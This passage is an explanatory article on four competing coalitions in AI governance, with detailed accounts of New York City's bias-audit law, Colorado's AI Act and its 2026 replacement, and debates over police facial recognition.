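# Competing coalitions in AI governance: ethics-pragmatists, ethics-activists, X-risk advocates and AI accelerators

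## What the four coalitions are and how observers came to sort them

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The people who try to influence it disagree about most things, including what the problem is. Ethics-pragmatists want regulators to deal with biased or faulty systems already in use. Ethics-activists want to reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. X-risk advocates want to prevent a future system from ending human control of the world, and AI accelerators think the rules themselves will do most of the damage. These four labels are good enough for most purposes, but the groups have no formal membership, and many people hold views from more than one.

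### Coalitions and problem definitions

Political scientists can describe rivalries of this kind with the advocacy coalition framework, a set of concepts that Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s for studying how policy on a subject changes over a decade or more. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines an advocacy coalition as a group of actors, such as officials, companies, charities, scientists or journalists, who share "policy core beliefs" and coordinate their behaviour "in a nontrivial manner". Policy core beliefs are convictions about the subject in hand. They are more specific than general moral commitments but broader than opinions on particular instruments, which people give up most easily. Coordination can range from swapping information to following a joint plan. Researchers who apply the framework usually find between one and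 five coalitions in a field. They also expect opponents in a heated dispute to exaggerate each other's power and malice, which they call the "devil shift".

Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes the founders, who include "problem perceptions" among the beliefs that members share. A problem definition is a group's account of what is wrong, who causes it and who should fix it. It narrows the possible remedies before anyone debates them. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how advocates frame social issues, gives US welfare reform as an example. States that understood the reform as a move from public assistance to jobs built training programmes and helped with childcare, while states that understood it as a call to cut the welfare rolls cut them.

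Carol Bacchi's *Comparing WPR and critical discourse analysis* describes WPR ("What's the problem represented to be?"), a method of starting from a proposed remedy and working out what problem it implies. Suppose software that ranks job applicants marks down women's résumés. Someone who sees a faulty tool will ask for an audit, and Tran's *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025) gives New York City's Local Law 144 as an example of bias audits in hiring. By Bacchi's method, the law implies that the problem is a biased tool and leaves out the employer's decision to let software do the screening. Someone who thinks employers and software vendors have too much power over applicants will start from that decision and may want to ban the tool.

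In a master's thesis at Leiden University, David Lake (2026) read the replies to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI as competing definitions of the problem and found that they clustered in ways that cut across industry and civil society. A person's employer therefore does not fully determine how they define the problem.

The coalition framework fits old disputes better than new ones, however. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed Swiss organisations on three new issues: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste and resistance to antimicrobial drugs. They asked each organisation which values it put first, which policy instruments it favoured and with whom it coordinated closely, and grouped the answers statistically. The groups based on values did not match those based on instruments. On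 fracking, six organisations stood apart on values and four others on instruments. On drug resistance, five farming, meat, pharmacy and veterinary associations opposed market regulation. These five reported 24% of the possible working ties with the majority, while members of the majority reported only 16% of the possible ties with one another.

These samples are small (22, 47 and 37 organisations), come from one country, and do not concern AI. Still, Ingold and colleagues count uncertainty about which level of government should act as one mark of a young field, and American politicians have not settled whether states or Congress should write the rules for AI. One should therefore expect loose and changeable alliances there.

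### The four coalitions

Ethics-pragmatists want to reduce the harms AI systems cause now, such as biased hiring and fraud, through existing law, technical standards, audits and impact assessments (documented studies of whom a system may harm). They assume AI will stay in use and that ordinary institutions can make it tolerable.

Ethics-activists trace many of the same harms to the concentration of wealth and power in a few technology companies. They want some systems, firms or data centres stopped and doubt that better documentation would be an adequate substitute.

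X-risk (existential risk) advocates worry most that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They want limits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and some want to halt further development.

AI accelerators want people to build and adopt AI faster because they expect it to bring growth, scientific discovery and national strength. They see most new regulation as the main danger.

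### Three maps with three camps each

Most observers have counted three camps. An early map of them, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), appeared in September of that year on Schneier on Security, the blog of security technologist Bruce Schneier. Schneier sorted people by the words they used. Some described the dangers of AI in terms of safety, some in terms of ethics or integrity, and others talked of security or economics. He called those who warn of extinction the doomsayers, and counted among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to today's systems. His reformers worry about racist policing, sexist hiring software and badly paid data workers, and his examples include Safiya Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini. His warriors talk about China, terrorists and national competitiveness, some out of real concern for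 security and some for money.

Schneier openly sides with the reformers, and this affects how he portrays the doomsayers, whose talk of extinction he calls "a misguided bet with our future". The warriors are his weakest category. It includes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in his account backed rules expensive enough to protect the leading companies from start-ups, and the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to speed the technology up. People who share a vocabulary may ask lawmakers for opposite things, so a legislator who sorted witnesses by their words would often misjudge which policies they support.

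Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, devised the sorting that has since become the most widely used. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, which announced a public discussion he moderated on 5 November 2025, describes its three camps. Accelerationists see AI as a force for human progress. Safetyists warn that its rapid development could bring existential risks faster than anyone can learn to control them. Skeptics distrust predictions of both salvation and doom and focus on how AI widens existing social and economic inequalities. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute spoke for the accelerationists, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for the safetyists, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies concentrated power in the technology industry, for the skeptics.

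According to almamater.at's *AI Triad*, a student-run account of the evening, Zittrain had the audience hum for the view closest to their own and heard some uncertainty and overlap. McGrail accepted much of what Crawford said about the benefits, and he agreed with Kak that concentrated control of AI is a major threat. The triad therefore describes what people emphasize. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer who took up a Berkman Klein fellowship to build on the triad, thinks the camps use words such as "risk" and "harm" to mean different things. He plans a tool that would separate disagreements over values from those over facts and those over method, but so far he has published only the plan.

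Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three camps more systematically in *The Stories We Govern By*. They look in each camp for a sociotechnical imaginary, the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared vision of the good future that science and technology should bring about. They closely read one text per camp. For existential risk, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. For accelerationism, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and for critical AI scholarship, the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. They ask four sets of questions about each text, covering what future it describes, whose interests and values count in it, what part science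 plays, and how much room people have to change course.

The texts differ about as much as one would expect on the first three comparisons. MIRI fears that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, whoever built it. Andreessen expects entrepreneurs and free markets to produce growth without a natural limit, and holds that technology can solve any material problem. DAIR's researchers want communities to help design the research that concerns them and to be paid for it, and they regard a decision not to build something as a legitimate result. From the fourth comparison, Oldenburg and Papyshev draw their main conclusion, that all three texts present the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, which is a global off switch for MIRI, an unregulated market for Andreessen and grassroots resistance for DAIR. They fear that governments that absorb this thinking will overlook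 more flexible policies.

The finding has limited reach because one text cannot represent a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves call the study a snapshot. They also selected groups that publish manifestos, a genre in which readers don't expect much doubt. The three texts serve different purposes too, since DAIR's describes how its staff should conduct research and was never a programme for legislators. The charge of determinism also seems weakest against DAIR, whose claim that AI will deepen inequality unless people resist is a conditional forecast. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that DAIR explicitly rejects deterministic stories.

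### Why the ethics camp needs two names

After comparing the three visions, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a different approach: cataloguing the harms that AI systems actually cause, testing rules on a small scale, revising them, and giving injured people a way to obtain redress. This is close to the ethics-pragmatist position, which has no separate category in their scheme. Their category of critical scholars is also somewhat inconsistent. They describe it as favourable to regulation and as an influence on the European Union's AI Act, but they also note that some critical scholars regard reform as futile.

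The triad has the same difficulty. Tran groups Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, with the skeptics, and gives that camp an agenda of "pragmatic adaptation". Tran also puts Kak in this camp, yet at Harvard she called the concentration of the industry an unmitigated bad and said that the current path of AI is broken. People who see AI as a normal technology will want institutions to adjust to it, while those who think its whole direction is wrong will want to change that direction. They could easily disagree over a bill that requires audits, because an audit may also serve as permission to continue as before, and separate names make that disagreement easier to see.

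The two groups overlap, since both use antitrust law and people move between them. Kak, for example, has advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency on which pragmatists rely heavily. It is also uncertain whether the pragmatists coordinate enough to count as a coalition in Sabatier's sense. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, lists the safety movement, an ethics and bias camp that has merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, and a pro-technology right. He does not count the "normal technology" view as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences, lobbies or spends millions on its behalf. (Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre supported by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety.) But his objection applies to one thesis by two academics, and the pragmatists also include auditors, standards bodies and civil-rights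 lawyers, who are better organised.

| Sorting | Ethics-pragmatists | Ethics-activists | X-risk advocates | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | Reformers | Reformers | Doomsayers | Some of the warriors |
| Berkman Klein Center | Skeptics | Skeptics | Safetyists | Accelerationists |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Critical AI scholars | Critical AI scholars | Existential risk proponents | Accelerationists |
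| Justen | No tribe | Ethics and bias, or "Bluesky AI" | AI safety | Effective accelerationists, later the Tech Right |

No published study appears to use exactly these four names, though some come close, such as Carvão's Harvard analysis, which maps public comments on federal policy onto a typology of AI worldviews. The four names are a sorting device, and many people would reject the one applied to them. Kak asked for more hopeful names than those in the triad. Other criteria would also group people differently. From the New World's *The AI Trident* sorts people by whether they give AI spiritual significance, which puts the most fervent accelerationists and doomers close together.

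*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) draws on studies of political conflict to warn that sorting opinions into mutually exclusive groups makes destructive conflict more likely. When people are less neatly sorted, there are more "surprising validators", members of one group whose agreement makes another group's case more believable.

### How the split became public, 2016 to 2023

The ethics and safety communities developed in parallel, with separate funders and meeting places. Justen traces much of the early energy behind AI ethics to 2016 research on racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools. That same year, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the risks of advanced AI an official focus, and it has since put more than $530 million into the cause.

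In 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Schneier on Security attributes the dismissal to her warnings about ever-larger language models and calls it a "signal moment" for the reformers. A few weeks later, in January 2021, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) urged the policy community to cooperate across its differences. The paper's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) distinguishes "near-term" concerns, such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias, from "long-term" concerns about far more capable systems.

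Outsiders could still miss the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, shortly after he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still found tension between the two and named it.

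ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks after Aaronson's talk, and the quarrel gained a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures. Researchers in AI ethics objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored the harm the industry was already doing. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

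Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022 as a half-philosophical movement for faster technological growth, and Andreessen's manifesto brought a milder version of it to a wider public in 2023. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* points out that the manifesto, which was popular in Silicon Valley, lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Grouping together researchers who were hostile to one another is a fair example of the devil shift.

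In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. In Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman described the affair as a clash between "doomers" on the board, who believed that AI could destroy humanity, and the accelerationists who opposed them. According to a January summary from the Berkman Klein Center (2024), he predicted that the struggle between those camps would define how AI evolves.

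## Ethics-pragmatists and regulation through audits, standards and existing law

Ethics-pragmatists work mostly in standards bodies, city agencies, civil-rights organisations and state legislatures, and had little part in the OpenAI boardroom fight. They deal with questions such as who gets a job interview, a mortgage or a hospital appointment. They think regulators can measure the harm AI does and reduce it by making the institutions that use it, which already answer to the law, follow set procedures. There is good evidence that such harms can be measured. It is less clear that anyone will enforce the procedures, and the record so far in New York City and Colorado is discouraging.

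### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, give the fullest statement of the theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should keep control of AI as they do of other tools, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

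Their argument depends on the gap between inventing a method and using it. A laboratory may produce a better model quickly, but a hospital or a bank then has to build a product around it, test it, change how its staff work and satisfy its regulators. With earlier technologies this took decades. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. On this view, the benefits and harms of AI arise mainly when organisations use it, so regulators should focus on those uses.

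One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had learned partly from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Outcome data from hospitals revealed the fault, without any need for a theory of machine intelligence.

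Much of the law that covers such failures applies whether or not AI is involved. A US lender that refuses credit must give its reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes employers liable for hiring methods that disproportionately screen out a protected group, unless they can show that the method is relevant to the job. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a discrimination suit against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Where existing law falls short, governments can add to it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the circuit breakers that regulators imposed on stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

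However, the effect of existing law depends on whether officials enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on disproportionate effects, which leaves most such claims to the states and private plaintiffs.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but argues that it does not follow that AI is normal. This objection has some force against the forecast but less against the regulatory programme, because a discriminatory résumé filter does harm now, whatever more powerful systems do later. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, similarly says that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and job losses.

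The two also have doubts about some of the coalition's favourite instruments. They agree with the governance scholars Marchant and Stevens that judging risks before deployment suits AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to foresee. They also warn that labelling a whole field such as hiring or insurance "high-risk" may be a category error, since one field can include both automated rejections and the scanning of paper forms. Both points apply to Colorado's 2024 law.

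### Principles without legal force

Most of the procedures that pragmatists favour began in non-binding documents. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It lists five things the public should be able to expect: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative when a system fails.

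In the Oxford podcast *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who led the work, describes how her office wrote the Blueprint. Her staff invited emails from the public, ran online workshops and kept two hours free every Tuesday for anyone who wanted to talk, including rabbis and high-school students. She admits that the Blueprint contained nothing new to specialists, but it mattered to her that the White House was saying these things in language that assumed no expertise. People cannot sue over the Blueprint, but teachers still use it now that the Biden administration has left office. Nelson calls it a kind of "civic infrastructure" because people stuck in an automated phone system can point to it and say that they should be able to reach a person.

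In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released the AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations can choose whether to use. It divides risk management into four functions and sets no pass mark for any of them. "Govern" covers who in the organisation answers for a system, and "map" covers the system's purpose and the people it affects. Under "measure", staff test for error, bias and security weaknesses, and under "manage" they act on the results, if necessary by withdrawing the system.

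Civil-rights and privacy groups want obligations as well as principles. In 2025 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large alliance of US advocacy organisations, published an Innovation Framework that guides developers from choosing a use to testing for discriminatory effects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group in Washington, rates bills partly on whether they limit data collection, require testing and provide for real enforcement.

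### How an impact assessment works

An organisation writes an impact assessment before it uses a system and updates the assessment afterwards. Colorado's 2024 law listed in detail what an assessment should contain. Suppose a hospital group wants software to score applications for nursing assistant jobs.

The group first writes down what the software is for, how recruiters will use the score, and what happens to people who score badly. It then lists the input data, such as work history and qualifications, and asks the vendor how it trained the software and where the software performs poorly. Next it works out who the software could harm and why. If the vendor trained the software on the group's past recruits, most of whom had unbroken careers, the score will probably penalise gaps in employment. These are more common among women who have looked after children and among people who have been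 ill. The group might remove employment gaps from the inputs, have a recruiter read every low-scoring application with a gap in it, or decide not to buy the software. It records its decision, how it will measure performance, what it will tell applicants, and who will monitor the results once the software is running. Under the Colorado law it would have had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial modification.

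The weakness of the assessment is that the organisation carries it out itself. In Colorado the attorney general could have demanded a copy, but applicants would not have seen it. The assessment's main use is to make someone ask about career gaps before signing the contract.

### How a bias audit works

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool's results for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates at least ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool.

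The central figure in the audit is simple to calculate. The auditor divides the number of people in a group whom the tool passed by the number who applied, which gives the selection rate, and then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose that the hospital group's software produced these results:

| Group | Applicants | Passed to interview | Selection rate | Ratio to highest rate |
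|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 63 | 21% | 0.70 |

Since 1978, US agencies have used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80, or four fifths, is generally evidence of adverse impact. Here the software would have needed to pass 72 women, nine more than it did, to reach that ratio. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Black women, because a tool can have acceptable ratios for women and for Black applicants overall and still reject Black women at a high rate.

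The ratio is easy to misread when numbers are small. If the software had passed 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women, the ratio would be 0.67, but passing two more women would raise it to 0.89. For tools that score people instead of passing or failing them, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But a tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median and still fill the top 5%, the only people a busy recruiter calls, almost entirely with men.

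The audit also does not identify the cause of a low ratio, which might be the penalty for career gaps or a real difference in qualifications. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to investigate the cause or to stop using the tool, however low the ratio, and its audits do not cover age or disability.

### What happened in New York

The best-known check on compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues. In the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

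This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or let it overrule human judgement, and each employer decides whether that describes its practice. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may think its tool falls outside the rules, or may be ignoring them, and outsiders cannot tell which. Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them, since a published ratio of 0.70 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue.

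The city also made little effort to find violations. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected three quarters of them.

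Too few employers have published bias audits for anyone to know whether the audits reduce discrimination. The more obvious lesson is about how the law was drafted. If every large employer had to declare whether it used a covered tool, failing to declare would be a violation, and the city could find it without waiting for complaints.

### Colorado's attempt at a duty of care

Colorado tried to go well beyond disclosure. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers of these systems and the organisations using them ("deployers") had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or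 impact, so a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

The law also offered companies some protection. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, a developer that made certain disclosures, including the information deployers needed for impact assessments, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Deployers would have had to run risk-management programmes and complete annual assessments, and the law named the NIST framework as one of the standards for judging whether a programme was reasonable. A company that had followed that voluntary framework would already have done much of what the law required.

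Colorado's governor signed the law with reservations, the National Law Review reported, and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state, according to the law firm Taft in *Colorado Act Legislation*. At a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

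Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department then sued to challenge the law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. An executive order of December 2025 had already directed the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, as part of a broader federal effort to override them. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the 2024 law in summer 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the litigation continued. No court decided whether the law was valid, so the suits did not settle whether a state may impose a duty of this kind.

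The legislature acted first. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official bill record, shows that the replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the 2024 law never took effect.

According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments. The remaining requirements mostly concern notice and recourse. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an organisation must tell people that it uses automated technology to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the technology's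 role in plain language within 30 days. They can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overturn the result, although only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Some of the changes would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to this kind of regulation. The law now applies only if the technology's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. It excludes routine scheduling, clerical uses and the summarising of documents for a human reader, which addresses much of the complaint about treating whole fields as high-risk. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and developers are not liable for uses they did not intend, market or contract for.

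The loss is still serious, because discrimination like that in the table above is visible only in the totals. A woman rejected by the hospital group's software will get a letter and may get a review. She won't learn from the letter that women passed at 70% of the rate for men, and nobody has to calculate that figure. EPIC complained, correctly, that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

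Defenders of the new law can answer that discrimination claims belong under discrimination law, which the new law leaves intact. Complying with it is no defence against such claims, and contracts between vendors and their customers can no longer shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other. Both must keep records for three years, which could help a plaintiff. This is a respectable pragmatist position, but it puts much of the burden on individuals who do not know they have a case.

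Enforcement looks weak too. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) raised the possibility in May that xAI's challenge could delay it. The attorney general's first report on enforcement is due in January 2028.

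### Does "responsible AI" give companies cover?

Ethics-activists see a pattern in which a company publishes principles, appoints an ethics team and pays for an audit, then cites these measures when legislators propose binding rules. The company can also dissolve the team or ignore the audit when either becomes inconvenient. Critics usually cite Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru as an example.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka's *The People Have Spoken* (2025), a study of the 10,068 published comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, gives the charge some support. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the full set by worldview. Established suppliers of business technology often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while the industry as a whole favoured minimal regulation. The study defines a responsible-AI advocate by concern for fairness, accountability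 and transparency, so a company can meet the definition without supporting any particular binding rule. The study therefore shows that the language of responsible AI is compatible with lobbying for minimal regulation, but it cannot show that companies adopted the language to avoid regulation.

Pragmatists tend to accept the facts but dispute the conclusion. They say voluntary standards give legislators something workable to make compulsory, as Colorado did with the NIST framework in 2024. Public promises also create liabilities, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that make false claims about their products. Nelson adds that companies need people to adopt their systems, which will be difficult while at least half the public distrusts them. She also says that some companies quietly want common rules so that careless competitors cannot undercut them.

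Colorado poses a problem for this reply. After two years of industry pressure, legislators of both parties voted almost unanimously for a change that removed the part of the state's 2024 law making voluntary practice mandatory. If some companies privately wanted binding rules, they did not prevail.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for ordinary policymaking rather than emergency powers and restrictions on which models companies may release. They admit that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking" after decades of adding veto points and procedure. They would still rather fix that process, because they expect the alternative to be executive action that restricts liberty more and works less well.

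## Ethics-activists and the campaign against concentrated corporate power

Ethics-activists would have expected Colorado's retreat. They think a law that requires companies to examine their own conduct will last only as long as companies tolerate it, because they have the money to get it changed. They would rather reduce the companies' power by banning some uses of AI, breaking up the largest firms, bargaining over the use of machines at work and refusing permission for data centres. They have good evidence that a few firms control the industry. Their victories have mostly been local, though, and the biggest, against data centres, probably depended on neighbours who have no particular view of corporate power.

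### The argument from ownership

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) makes the fullest case against concentrated corporate power. It starts from the resources needed to build a large model, which include vast computing power, data, specialist staff and a way to reach customers. A handful of technology giants control most of these, so new companies depend on them. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that even a famous start-up cannot reach the public without a larger firm's infrastructure.

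Ethics-activists also argue that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Banks, employers, police forces and immigration agencies use it to judge people who cannot opt out and often do not know about it. These organisations save money, but the people they judge suffer the consequences of any mistakes.

If an audit led the hospital group's software vendor to raise the pass rate for women from 70% to 95% of the rate for men, applicants still could not refuse to be scored, and nurses would still have had no say in whether software should choose their colleagues. If the vendor sold the same product to every hospital in the region, one bad score could count against an applicant at all of them. An activist would consider these the main harms, and the audit would have fixed none of them.

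The report's economic claims have held up less well. In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues called the AI industry a bubble and wrote that profit-making uses did not exist and were not "even on the horizon". By August 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to The Business Times. Revenue is not profit, so this does not refute the claim, but it makes it look much too confident. Their main argument does not depend on the claim, because they hold that the industry's power is harmful "whether or not the technology even works well", and a profitable industry would arguably give them more reason for concern.

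They also write that AI products "always, eventually" make life worse for the most marginalised people. A decade of documented failures can show that such harm is common but not that it is universal, and activists themselves build systems they expect to do good.

DAIR, which Timnit Gebru founded after Google dismissed her, is the best example. It is willing to leave some systems unbuilt, but it does not reject AI. *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, the MacArthur Foundation's page on an $800,000 grant made in 2025, describes DAIR's view that AI can be beneficial when diverse people shape it through deliberate processes. DAIR supports groups that build tools for neglected languages. The foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* gives the example of Tigrinya, which roughly seven million people speak in Ethiopia and which existing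 tools support poorly. TIME reports that Gebru and her colleagues also study the badly paid workers who label data for AI companies, many of them in the Global South. DAIR therefore judges a system partly by who chose to build it and who did the work.

### Police facial recognition: audit it or ban it

Activists and pragmatists can agree on nearly all the facts about facial recognition and still want different laws. Police use the technology to compare a crime scene photograph with a database, or to scan crowds with live cameras for people on a watchlist.

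Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a railway station, ten of whom are on the watchlist. The software spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 100 people, so only 9 of about 109 alerts are correct. A pragmatist would require the vendor to make the software more accurate and the police to measure errors separately for each racial group. If the false-alert rate fell to one in 10,000, about 10 alerts would be wrong and 9 right, and an officer could check each one before stopping anybody. Detroit accepted similar rules in 2024 to settle a suit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Officers there may no longer arrest someone based only on a match.

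Publicity about errors can also improve the software. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The companies reduced these errors after the results came out.

Activists answer that equal accuracy would not spread the burden equally. If police put most of their cameras in Black neighbourhoods, Black residents would face most of the false alerts, even from software that recognised every face equally well. Perfect software would also let police list everyone who attended a demonstration. In a 2023 critique of audits, the AI Now Institute quotes a question from the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald that error rates cannot settle: "even if a system executes its task perfectly,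 would it be just?"

AI Now criticizes audits and impact assessments in general as procedural, meaning that they require a company to inspect and document a system but put no use off limits, so a large company can treat them as a cost of doing business. AI auditing was also a young field, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) quotes Meredith Whittaker, then AI Now's faculty director, describing it as "sort of an aspirational category". The US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that it supported voluntary frameworks such as NIST's and thought prescriptive rules premature. Google was not the only company to get rid of internal critics. Twitter dissolved its ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

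The critique is much stronger against audits that companies commission than against those that outsiders carry out. AI Now itself credits outside audits, including *Gender Shades* and a 2022 study of London's live facial recognition, with bringing people into the campaign. The London study examined the legal basis and oversight of police use as well as accuracy, and called for a ban in public places. *Outsider Oversight* traces voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and redesigned products to outside audits, and it criticises American proposals for relying on audits that the companies under review control and pay for. A pragmatist and an activist could therefore commission the same study but disagree about whether any result could make the system acceptable.

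Bans on facial recognition have had real results, but some have been relaxed or circumvented. San Francisco barred its own agencies, including the police, from using the technology in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Amazon suspended sales of its software to police in June 2020. But New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022, less than two years after adopting it, and The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A ban is easier to enforce than a fairness standard because any use violates it, but someone still has to monitor compliance. A ban also means forgoing the tool's help in solving crimes, a trade-off that activists accept and most police forces do not. European groups in the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition make a similar case about borders and migration.

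### The TESCREAL argument

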